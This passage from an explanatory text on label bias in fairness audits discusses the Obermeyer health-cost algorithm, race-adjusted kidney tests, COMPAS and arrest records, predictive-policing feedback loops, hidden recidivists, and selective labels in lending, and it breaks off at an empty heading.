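Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the sample, the inputs and the training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the study appeared, they planned to develop this work into a better measure of health for a future version of the product.

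Predicting cost was standard practice. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies had built similar tools. Care management programs were also partly meant to save money. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programs do not reduce spending overall. They prevent medical crises while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that only wanted to save money would therefore have had reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

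The study did not name the product, but New York's insurance and health regulators identified it as Impact Pro in a letter to UnitedHealth, the parent company of the software firm Optum. According to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, the regulators called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that they told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study's findings. Neither the study nor the letter shows what Impact Pro and its competitors predict today.

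The Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) tells developers to start by defining the information an ideal algorithm would provide and, if that is a health need, to state exactly which need. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that conventional tests of validity would have approved cost as a label. That is plausible for tests that pool all patients, since sick people do cost more. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by using a fairly conventional test, a comparison with other measures of health, run separately for each group.

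### What a second label can reveal

Spending and illness counts are both imperfect proxies for need. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, studied audits that use one such proxy to test for sufficiency, meaning equal outcomes across groups at equal scores. What such an audit implies about the true outcome depends on whether the proxy is an effect or a cause of that outcome.

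Spending is an effect of need because illness leads to treatment, which leads to bills. A proxy of this kind is unbiased if people with the same true outcome have the same chance of each recorded value, whatever their group. Spending fails this test if equally ill Black patients receive less care.

A proxy can also be a cause of the true outcome. A hospital that wants to prevent strokes might train a model to predict high blood pressure. This proxy is unbiased if people with the same blood pressure have strokes equally often in every group. If one group has more strokes at the same blood pressure, perhaps because its members get treatment later, the proxy is biased even if every reading is correct.

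For an unbiased effect with yes-or-no values, the reasoning follows from the earlier formula for calibration. If r and w, the shares of true positives and true negatives that the record marks as positive, are the same in every group, a true risk of q appears in the record as

rq + w(1 − q) = w + (r − w)q

Two groups with the same q also have the same recorded risk, so a difference in recorded risk means that their values of q differ too. A score that fails on the proxy therefore also fails on the true outcome.

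A pass is weaker evidence. The gap between groups in the record is r − w times the true gap, so with r = 0.6 and w = 0.4, a true gap of 10 percentage points shrinks to 2 and might be indistinguishable from sampling error. When the true outcome has many levels, as illness does, differences can also cancel out. For example, one group might have more very sick people and more healthy people than the other, but the same average spending. To infer that the score passes on the true outcome, Mhasawade and colleagues must also assume that the proxy is informative enough and that no such cancellation hides a gap. They leave the exact form of this assumption to future work.

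The result is reversed when the proxy is a cause of the true outcome. A score that meets the fairness criterion on an unbiased cause also meets it on the true outcome, but a score that fails on the cause is sure to fail on the true outcome only under the extra assumption.

| Proxy | If the score passes on the proxy | If the score fails on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased effect of the true outcome | It passes on the true outcome, given the extra assumption | It fails on the true outcome |
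| Unbiased cause of the true outcome | It passes on the true outcome | It fails on the true outcome, given the extra assumption |
| Biased effect or cause | It fails on the true outcome, given the extra assumption | No firm conclusion |

Mhasawade and colleagues checked these relationships on artificial data, with 10,000 people in each of four causal set-ups, and the results generally agreed with them. A model trained on a biased proxy met the fairness criterion when tested against that proxy, but failed it when tested against the true outcome or the unbiased proxies. As the formula predicts, the failure appeared smaller on the noisier of two unbiased proxies.

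The hospital's score roughly meets the fairness criterion on spending but fails it on illness counts. Both are effects of health, so if both were unbiased, the failure on illness counts would imply a failure on true health, which should also appear in spending. If the extra assumption holds, at least one of the two labels must therefore be biased. The audit results cannot show which one, but the laboratory results and what researchers know about access to care suggest that spending is biased. Mhasawade and colleagues assume the illness count is unbiased and acknowledge that their method needs at least one unbiased proxy.

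They then reanalysed the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which imitates 48,784 patient-years without revealing real patients' data. They first trained a model to predict spending without using race. At the 55th percentile of its score, White patients cost more than Black patients, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. An auditor who trusted spending as a measure of need would have concluded that the model overestimated Black patients' need. Adding race as an input removed the gap in spending at that percentile but widened the gap in chronic conditions, making the model worse for Black patients by that measure.

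*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests AEquity, a method that examines how readily a model can learn a label in each group. The paper reports that small samples are enough to choose the least biased label among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The test used 1,024 records, 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients.

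### Illness counts are also records of care

The count includes a chronic condition only after a doctor has seen the patient and recorded it. If Black patients have less access to care, the count may miss more of their illnesses, just as spending understates their needs. In this sample, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits per year than White patients (4.3 versus 4.9), although they had more emergency visits and hospital stays.

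This objection suggests that the bias is larger than the study estimated. Suppose the records contain 90% of White patients' conditions and 80% of Black patients' conditions. The recorded averages at the 97th percentile, 3.8 and 4.8, would then correspond to true averages of 4.2 and 6.0, and the gap would be 1.8 conditions instead of 1.0. The gap would disappear only if the records were less complete for White patients than for Black patients. Even if they contained all of the Black patients' conditions, they would have to omit about a fifth of the White patients' conditions.

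The laboratory results do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis, but they exist only for patients who had the test. If doctors test White patients routinely and Black patients only when they seem ill, the tested Black patients will be sicker than Black patients in general, which would exaggerate the gap. Blood pressure is less prone to this problem because clinics measure it at most visits. It also showed a gap, so selective testing is unlikely to explain the whole result.

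A model trained on illness counts would reproduce the errors in those counts. Under the assumed recording rates of 80% for Black patients and 90% for White patients, Black patients would have 12.5% more true illness than White patients with the same recorded count. The 26.7% share of Black patients chosen by the retrained model would then be too low, and the manufacturer's 84% reduction would overstate how much of the true gap had closed. The actual recording rates can't be determined from the data, so the direction of the correction is easier to defend than its size. Whichever label the hospital uses, it also assumes that the sickest patients gain most from the program.

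### Asking patients about their pain

Sometimes researchers can get a label from patients instead of from the health system. Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) did this in a study of knee arthritis, summarized in slides from the National Academies. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade. The extra pain may come from stress or other causes outside the knee, or the standard grading scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, may miss some of the damage.

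Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone, using 25,049 images from 2,877 people, and tested it on 1,295 other people. Training it on the radiologists' grades, the usual way to automate X-ray grading, would have reproduced whatever the scale misses.

Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Comparing patients with the same grade from a radiologist reduced the gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while comparing patients with the same network score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to have a visible cause in the knee. Networks trained without any Black patients explained less of the gap than networks trained on equally large but diverse samples, so the diversity of the training sample mattered as well as the label.

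Reported pain could also be a biased label. If stress increases Black patients' pain and the network can recognize race from an X-ray, it could predict more pain for them for reasons unrelated to their knees. Pierson and colleagues found that the network also predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades did within racial groups, so it had learned something real about knees. Race recognition could still account for part of the 43%. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades.

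If the network's score replaced the grade and the same number of knees were counted as severe, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery would double, from 11% to 22%. The study did not test whether these patients would benefit from surgery. According to the slides, X-rays paired with patients' accounts of their pain are much rarer than X-rays with radiologists' readings, which every hospital has on file.

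### Diagnoses that depend on race by definition

Some diagnostic measures are themselves calculated differently for different groups. Here & Now's *Race-adjusted medical test scores harm Black patients* (2026) recounts that for decades, standard medical practice gave Black and white patients different scores for identical test results. The best-known example is kidney function, which doctors estimate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The estimate is called the eGFR. Older equations gave Black patients a higher eGFR, indicating healthier kidneys, for the same blood result. With a 16% adjustment, for example, a patient with an unadjusted eGFR of 18 gets 21, which is too high for a transplant waiting list with a cutoff of 20. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

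A model can reproduce this adjustment just as the clinic's tool reproduced the doctors' oversights, but the bias is easier to correct because it follows a known formula. An auditor with the original blood results can recalculate every diagnosis without the adjustment and repeat the fairness test.

Removing race does not guarantee that the new label is right. If creatinine relates to kidney function differently in two groups, a single equation will be wrong for at least one of them. According to Pharmacy Times (2026), equations that combine creatinine with cystatin C, another substance in the blood, show promise where doctors need more precision or creatinine alone may be unreliable. In its 2024 guidelines, quoted in the same article, the international kidney organization KDIGO says that eGFR equations should not include race.

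Race adjustments affect other diagnoses, and not always in the same direction. Temple Health, a member of a Philadelphia coalition that removed the adjustment from lung function tests, expects doctors to diagnose lung disease earlier in Black and Asian patients. If that is right, the old diagnoses missed more cases in those groups. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* describes a heart disease calculator that estimated a higher risk for Black patients than for other patients with the same risk factors, which may have led doctors to prescribe them more statins. The race adjustment is now optional in the nationally used version.

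Health systems are still removing race from clinical algorithms. In 2025, For The Record, a magazine about health records, cited a study that identified 48 clinical calculators, only seven of which had dropped race as a predictor. CERCA, a New York City coalition, reported that its seven health systems removed the race adjustment from one of three priority algorithms between 2021 and 2023. A race-free kidney equation has existed since 2021, but McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, writes that health systems have adopted it unevenly. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) nevertheless finds that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

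During this transition, different hospitals can define the same disease differently. A Black patient with a borderline blood result may have kidney disease on record at a hospital that uses the new equation but not at one that uses the old equation. If a hospital switches equations between two audits, a model's recorded error rates for Black patients can change even if the model, the patients and their blood results stay the same.

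## Arrest used as the label for offending

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant wants to know whether that person will commit a new offence. Many offences never come to light, so the people who build and test risk scores use a new arrest as the label. Whether an arrest follows an offence depends partly on where the police patrol and whether the victim calls them, and both can differ between groups. Courts have no direct measurement of crime that an auditor could use to check the label, as a blood result can be used to check a kidney diagnosis.

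### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, published the best-known audit of such a score in 2016. Its reporters obtained COMPAS scores for defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records. Scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats 5 and above as a prediction that the person will offend again. These are its counts after two years:

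| | Black, score 1–4 | Black, score 5–10 | White, score 1–4 | White, score 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for White defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, here the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low risk, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for White defendants. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

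Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high score meant much the same for both races, since 63% of high-scoring Black defendants and 59% of high-scoring White defendants had a new arrest. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended the score because it was calibrated by race. COMPAS could not have passed both sides' tests, because the recorded base rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. ProPublica stood by its findings and argued that the score looks very different to the defendants it wrongly marks as future criminals.

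Northpointe and ProPublica both used arrests to count the score's mistakes. According to Northpointe's guide, the score predicts a new offence within two years, but in its own 2009 study the company counted arrests that led to charges, and ProPublica counted new arrests. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a separate mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset, which raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This distorted the predictive values but hardly changed the error rates.

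Even a corrected dataset would label some people who reoffended but were not arrested (hidden recidivists) as non-recidivists, and some people whom the police arrested by mistake as recidivists. How these errors affect the comparison between races depends on whether Black and White people who offend are equally likely to be arrested, and the evidence on that varies by type of crime.

### Drug offences

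The evidence of unequal arrests is strongest for drugs. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell cite a 2014 Brookings analysis which found that, in surveys, White Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black Americans for drug offences.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared estimated drug use with drug arrests in Oakland, California. They built a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics and used a national health survey to estimate how many drug users lived in each grid square. The estimated users were spread across the city roughly in line with population. But drug arrests in 2010 clustered in two areas with mostly non-white, low-income residents, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside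 them.

National survey rates may not fit Oakland exactly, and some people conceal their drug use from interviewers. Lum and Isaac reply that people have much stronger reasons to conceal it from the police. Another limitation is that the survey estimates measure use, while officers can see a sale on a street corner more easily than use at home. Some of the gap might therefore come from where people use and sell drugs rather than from police decisions. Arrest would still be a biased label for drug offending, since people who broke the same law would have different chances of being arrested.

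### Violent offences

Officers have less discretion over violent crimes, so researchers often test risk scores on arrests for violence alone. The racial mix of people arrested for violent crimes also roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in national surveys. Beck and Blumstein concluded in 2018 that these arrests could be an almost racially unbiased measure of offending.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines this using about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The table shows how often an incident led to an arrest, followed by the average gap between White and Black offenders within a state.

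| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

For robbery and assault, White offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, the opposite of the pattern for drugs. Much of the gap comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates, but Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with White offenders.

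Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, particularly less serious crimes, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data cannot separate the two. Some agencies may also leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest, which would inflate their arrest rates.

When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the remaining racial difference in the likelihood of arrest was close to zero for assaults and larger for robbery. White offenders were usually more likely than Black offenders to be arrested if the victim was White, but this pattern weakened or reversed if the victim was Black. They also cite a study that held the crime constant by comparing Black and White people who offended together, in which the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested.

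Differences in arrest rates between cities can mislead an auditor even if the police in each city are even-handed. Suppose that 1,000 defendants in Memphis and 1,000 in Nashville are awaiting trial, and 300 in each city go on to commit one simple assault that the police hear about. At arrest rates of 26% in Memphis and 54% in Nashville, police would arrest 78 of them in Memphis and 162 in Nashville. A statewide score that gave both groups the same risk would be right about offending but would fail a calibration test on arrests. If the developer halved the scores in Memphis, the new score would pass the test but would treat people who were equally likely to offend differently.

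### From an offence to a new arrest

The arrest rates above cover only crimes that the police know about. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, cite a 2018 national survey in which victims had reported to the police 63% of robberies, 61% of aggravated assaults, 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes. Across all incidents in the 16 states, including those with several victims or offenders, police made arrests in 24% of robberies, 50% of both kinds of assault and 24% of rapes. Multiplying the two sets of rates gives a rough estimate of the chance that an offence leads to an arrest: 15% for robbery, 31% for aggravated assault, 19% for simple assault and 6% for rape.

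Differences in reporting may also offset the gap in arrests. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44% of assaults by Black offenders on Black victims, compared with 25–33% for other combinations. Because most assaults involve two people of the same race, the 44% figure applies to most assaults by Black offenders. If police arrest 43% of Black and 57% of White offenders in the assaults they hear about, an assault leads to an arrest about 19% of the time for Black offenders and 14–19% of the time for White offenders. These rates come from different years and places, so they don't establish which group faces more arrests per assault, but they show how relying on police records alone could lead to the wrong answer.

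A two-year arrest label also depends on how often a person offends. If each simple assault has a 19% chance of leading to an arrest, independently of the others, a person who commits one assault has an 81% chance of remaining a hidden recidivist, while a person who commits ten has a 12% chance (0.81 to the tenth power). Offenders differ in how easily they escape arrest, and Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that very frequent offenders face a lower risk of arrest per crime. Still, hidden recidivists probably include many people who offend only occasionally.

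The chance of arrest also depends on the type of offence. A score trained on arrests for any violent crime will tend to underestimate the risk posed by people who commit rape, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that developers either account for this or predict one type of crime at a time.

### Patrols that follow past records

Police departments also use recorded crime to decide where to patrol, and the patrols then create new records. Lum and Isaac studied this with a published algorithm from PredPol, a large American vendor of such software. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks. In one version, the predicted rate in an area at time t is

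λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is a constant background rate and each earlier recorded crime, at time tᵢ, adds an amount that fades with time. The parameter θ sets the size of the aftershocks and ω how quickly they fade.

Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records for every day of 2011. It would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups. They then assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to the data. The algorithm's estimates of crime became increasingly concentrated in the places it had already chosen.

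PredPol objected that it does not use drug offences or arrests to make its predictions. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the research group HRDAG, Lum explains that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. But The Markup (2021) notes that the Oakland study did not use PredPol's actual predictions. The study therefore shows what the algorithm would do with drug records, not what PredPol did in any city.

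Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved how strong this feedback can become in a simple model. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each day the officer chooses between them at random, with probabilities equal to their shares of the crimes recorded so far. Any crime the officer finds joins the record. Suppose a share x of patrols goes to A, and a patrol finds a crime with probability λ_A in A and λ_B in B. The share of new records that come from A is then

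xλ_A / (xλ_A + (1 − x)λ_B)

If the crime rates are 10% in neighbourhood A and 11% in neighbourhood B, and patrols start evenly divided, 47.6% of new records come from A. Patrols then shift slightly towards B, which lowers A's share of new records further. When A gets 20% of patrols, it supplies 18.5% of new records. In the long run the officer goes only to B, although its crime rate is one percentage point higher. If the two rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the initial records, so the officer never learns that the neighbourhoods are alike.

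Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols find. If 90% of patrols go to neighbourhood A and the rest go to neighbourhood B, the department discards 90% of the crimes officers find in A and 10% of those they find in B. If x is the share of patrols sent to A, and λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates, the new records from the two neighbourhoods are proportional to x(1 − x)λ_A and (1 − x)xλ_B, so their ratio equals the ratio of the crime rates.

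Most crimes are recorded because someone calls the police, not because a patrol finds them. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), around 80% of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. Ensign and colleagues extended their model to include reports from the public. They applied it to two Oakland areas with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, so the first area should get 56.7% of patrols. If the model uses only crimes found by patrols, that area ends up with all the patrols. If reports and patrol findings have equal weight, their formula gives it about 60%. If patrol findings made up only 6% of records, its share would be off by less than half a percentage point.

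In this model, runaway feedback is a much greater danger for drug offences than for burglary, because drug offences seldom have a victim who calls the police. In simulations, however, PredPol's algorithm seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many crime reports. Ensign and colleagues also had to assume that reports and patrol findings follow the true crime rate, but they acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting does not.

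Another assumption is that patrols discover crime but do not prevent it. Akpinar and colleagues cite a randomized trial in Pittsburgh in which 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots led to only four arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction. Where patrols prevent crime without making arrests, recorded crime falls, and the algorithm will tend to send later patrols elsewhere.

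### Crimes that victims do not report

Vendors who train models only on victims' reports avoid part of the feedback problem, but their data still depend on who calls the police. Suppose one district has 100 robberies and victims report 20% of them, while another has 60 and victims report 40%. The police record 20 robberies in the first district and 24 in the second, so the second gets the patrols.

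Akpinar and colleagues simulated how uneven crime reporting affects predictive policing in Bogotá, Colombia. They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across 19 districts and asks victims whether they told the police. They simulated crimes and trained a model similar to PredPol's only on those that victims would have reported. The predicted hot spots moved away from districts with high crime and low reporting, towards districts with high or medium crime and high reporting. A police department that followed the predictions would have patrolled some places too much and others too little.

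Poor or Black neighbourhoods in the United States do not always report crime at lower rates. Assaults between Black people have a high reporting rate, and Akpinar and colleagues cite research that found no consistent link between a neighbourhood's poverty and its reporting. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), a simulation of Baltimore, applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood and treats the police database as a complete list of crimes. The paper acknowledges both as limitations and warns that the direction of the bias could reverse over longer periods.

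*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas and flags areas that differ. An unusual pattern may be a reason to investigate, but the method does not estimate how many crimes are missing from the record.

### How many hidden recidivists would change the COMPAS findings

Nobody can count the hidden recidivists in Broward County, so Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell used a sensitivity analysis to calculate how many there would have to be to overturn the findings about COMPAS. To simplify the analysis, they assumed that police never arrest anyone who did not reoffend and that every Black defendant who reoffended was arrested, though they call these assumptions implausible in practice. Hidden recidivists then exist only among White defendants, and α is the share of all White defendants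 who are hidden recidivists. One can also read α as the extra hidden recidivism among White defendants compared with Black defendants.

Let h₀ be the number of hidden recidivists with low scores and h₁ the number with high scores. Moving them to the correct row of ProPublica's table gives

| White defendants | Score 1–4 | Score 5–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,139 − h₀ | 349 − h₁ |
| Reoffended | 461 + h₀ | 505 + h₁ |

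and the true rates follow directly:

false positive rate = (349 − h₁) / (1,488 − h₀ − h₁)

false negative rate = (461 + h₀) / (966 + h₀ + h₁)

positive predictive value = (505 + h₁) / 854

Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell paid special attention to α = 0.12, because White defendants would then reoffend as often as Black defendants. In ProPublica's data, about 296 of the 2,454 White defendants would then be hidden recidivists. Each rate is highest or lowest when all 296 have high scores or all have low scores.

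| | White, recorded | White, possible true values at α = 0.12 | Black, recorded and assumed true |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 4–29% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 37–60% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 59% | 59–94% | 63% |

In this scenario, Black and White defendants reoffend at equal rates, yet the false positive rate is still at least 15 percentage points lower for White defendants than for Black defendants, and the false negative rate is at least 8 points higher. These gaps therefore do not reflect unequal rates of reoffending, which is a common defence of COMPAS's unequal error rates.

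The gaps may even be wider than ProPublica reported. Of the White defendants without a new arrest, 23% had high scores. Removing hidden recidivists from this group raises its false positive rate, and so narrows that gap, only if fewer than 23% of them had high scores. Of the White defendants with a new arrest, 52% had high scores. Adding hidden recidivists to this group lowers its false negative rate, and so narrows that gap, only if more than 52% of them had high scores. The two gaps therefore cannot both shrink, and both grow if the share of hidden recidivists with high scores is between 23% and 52%.

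Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell think it unlikely that hidden recidivists, who reoffended without being arrested, scored higher than those who were arrested. This fits the earlier arithmetic if people who offend only once or twice, who are the most likely to escape arrest, also tend to get lower scores. If hidden recidivists did score lower, COMPAS underestimated the risk of White recidivists even more often than ProPublica found.

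The ranges are wide because the analysis makes no assumption about which White defendants are hidden recidivists. Arrest may depend on the same features as the score. Suppose everyone with a certain feature reoffends, but police catch only 60% of them and every recidivist without it. The hidden recidivists would then all have high scores if the feature produces a high score, or all have low scores if it produces a low one. The recorded data cannot rule out either extreme. In more realistic simulations, where the chance of arrest rose or fell gradually with risk, hidden recidivists appeared across the whole range of scores, so the true values probably lie well inside the bounds.

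How well COMPAS ranks defendants is just as uncertain. When arrest is the label, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen recidivist a higher score than a randomly chosen non-recidivist is about 0.69 for both races. For White defendants, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76 at α = 0.05, and from 0.51 (barely better than guessing) to 0.84 at α = 0.12.

The conclusion that the gaps may grow depends on the missing arrests being those of White defendants, which is plausible for drug offences but doubtful for robbery and assault. Suppose instead that the records for White defendants are complete, and that police fail to arrest a fifth of Black recidivists, whose scores resemble those of the other Black recidivists. About 475 Black defendants recorded as non-recidivists would then have reoffended, 342 of them with high scores. The false positive rate for Black defendants would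 fall from 45% to 35%, and the gap between the races from 21 points to 12. To tell which scenario is closer to the truth, an auditor would need to know which offences the defendants in Broward County committed.

### Calibration in Florida and Pennsylvania

Northpointe's claim that COMPAS is calibrated is even more sensitive to hidden recidivists. One standard test of calibration fits a model that predicts rearrest from the score and the defendant's race, and the score passes if race adds nothing significant. COMPAS passes when the outcome is rearrest. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell found that it could fail when the outcome is reoffending at α = 0.04 if the hidden recidivists had certain scores, and that α = 0.07 could be enough whatever their scores. In ProPublica's counts, α = 0.07 means about 172 White defendants, so police would have to miss about 15% of White recidivists and no Black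 ones. White defendants would then reoffend more often than Black defendants with the same score, which would make the score too harsh on Black defendants.

A second test, the chi-squared test, compares the two races at each score from 1 to 10. COMPAS again passes easily on arrests, with a p-value of 0.49. It would fail if there were 20 hidden recidivists, fewer than 1% of White defendants, all with a score of 8, where the recorded gap between the races was largest. They seem unlikely to all have the same score, but when Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell limited the hidden share to a tenth of the recidivists at each score, 30 spread over scores 6, 7 and 8 were enough to make COMPAS fail. The finding that COMPAS is calibrated by race is therefore weak evidence about reoffending unless the arrest records are nearly complete, or equally incomplete for both races.

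Hidden recidivists can also explain an apparent failure. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell built their own risk score from data on everyone whom Pennsylvania's criminal courts sentenced between 2004 and 2006. When they tested it on 55,031 offenders, it was clearly miscalibrated. The coefficient for White offenders was negative, meaning that they had fewer new arrests than Black offenders with the same score, so the score overestimated their risk. (One passage in the paper states the opposite, but hidden White recidivists could not repair a score that already underestimated White risk.)

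Of 31,607 White offenders, 13,552 had a new arrest. If another 1,001 with suitable scores had reoffended without being arrested, counting them would be enough for the score to pass the chi-squared test. The police would have to miss only 6.9% of White recidivists (1,001 of 14,553) beyond any they miss among Black offenders. If they do miss that many, the obvious correction, lowering White offenders' scores, would make the score unfair and widen the gap in how the courts treat the two races.

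### Narrower assumptions

An auditor can replace the ranges with single numbers by assuming that, within each race, a recidivist's chance of escaping arrest does not depend on their features. The formulas given earlier for the clinic then apply. With 296 hidden recidivists, the false negative rate for White defendants stays at 48%, the false positive rate falls from 23% to 16%, and the positive predictive value rises from 59% to 77%. COMPAS would look harsher on Black defendants by both sides' standards. But the assumption is hard to defend if police catch frequent offenders more often than occasional ones, or people in Nashville more often than people in Memphis.

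Even then, the auditor has to know how many recidivists escaped arrest. One way to estimate this is to assume that the features identify some defendants who are certain to reoffend. If only 85% of these people have a new arrest, police must have missed the other 15%. Using this method with four kinds of model, Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell estimated that 12–18% of White recidivists and 7–12% of Black recidivists in the COMPAS data escaped arrest. Under the stronger assumption that the features determine exactly who reoffends, the estimates rose to about 55% and 43%. The models predicted arrests correctly only 66% of the time, and a model that cannot identify the people most likely to reoffend makes arrest records look less complete than they are. Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell attribute the higher figures for White defendants to the poor models and unrealistic assumptions, so these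 estimates are not evidence of unequal policing.

The same method works without assuming that Black defendants' records are complete, because the bounds for each race depend only on that race's own hidden recidivists. But the comparison between races becomes less certain. To tell whether the true gap is wider than the recorded one, the auditor needs limits on four unknowns, the numbers of hidden recidivists with high and with low scores in each race. Wrongful arrests would add more unknowns.

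Fogliato and colleagues doubt that police records can supply these numbers. The FBI data leave out unreported crimes and do not identify offenders, so researchers cannot follow one person from release to the next offence. Fogliato and colleagues suggest adding victim surveys and studies that ask people about their own offending. Most of these self-report studies cover young people in a few places (one covers adolescents in Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona), so their rates may not hold for adults in Broward County.

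## Outcomes that the decision itself hides

If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can learn whether that person would have committed a new offence if released. Likewise, a bank sees repayment only from the people it lent to. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels, because a label exists only for people who received a particular decision. The missing outcomes can mislead a fairness audit even if the recorded ones contain no errors, such as a released defendant's new offence that never led to an arrest.

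### A stricter bar for one group

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, a and b, and half of each group would repay. In both groups, 300 people score 0.8, 400 score 0.5 and 300 score 0.2, and these scores are their true chances of repaying. Past loan officers lent to everyone who scored 0.8 and to nobody who scored 0.2. Of those who scored 0.5, they lent to all 400 in group a but only 120 in group b, picked at random. The bank now tests a rule that would approve only people who score 0.8.

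| | Group a, all applicants | Group a, borrowers only | Group b, all applicants | Group b, borrowers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers who score 0.8 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Other repayers | 260 | 200 | 260 | 60 |
| Defaulters who score 0.8 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Other defaulters | 440 | 200 | 440 | 60 |
| True positive rate of the rule | 48% | 55% | 48% | 80% |
| False positive rate of the rule | 12% | 23% | 12% | 50% |

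The rule treats the groups identically, but an auditor using the loan files would conclude that it favours group b. The repayers it misses all have lower scores, and the files contain 200 of them from group a and only 60 from group b. The stricter the officers were with a group, the fewer of the repayers missed by the rule the auditor can see.

Demographic parity is again unaffected, because the bank can check it on all applicants. Calibration also holds in the files, but only because the officers chose borrowers at random from people with the same score. If they had interviewed group b's middle scorers and lent to the 120 most reliable, perhaps 70% of those borrowers would have repaid, and a score of 0.5 would look too low for group b.

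An audit of the officers' own decisions would reveal even less. The officers lent to 88% of the repayers in group a and 60% of those in group b, but every recorded repayer received a loan, so the recorded true positive rate is 100% for both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a decision maker who checks equal opportunity only among accepted people will always find it satisfied.

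### Residual unfairness

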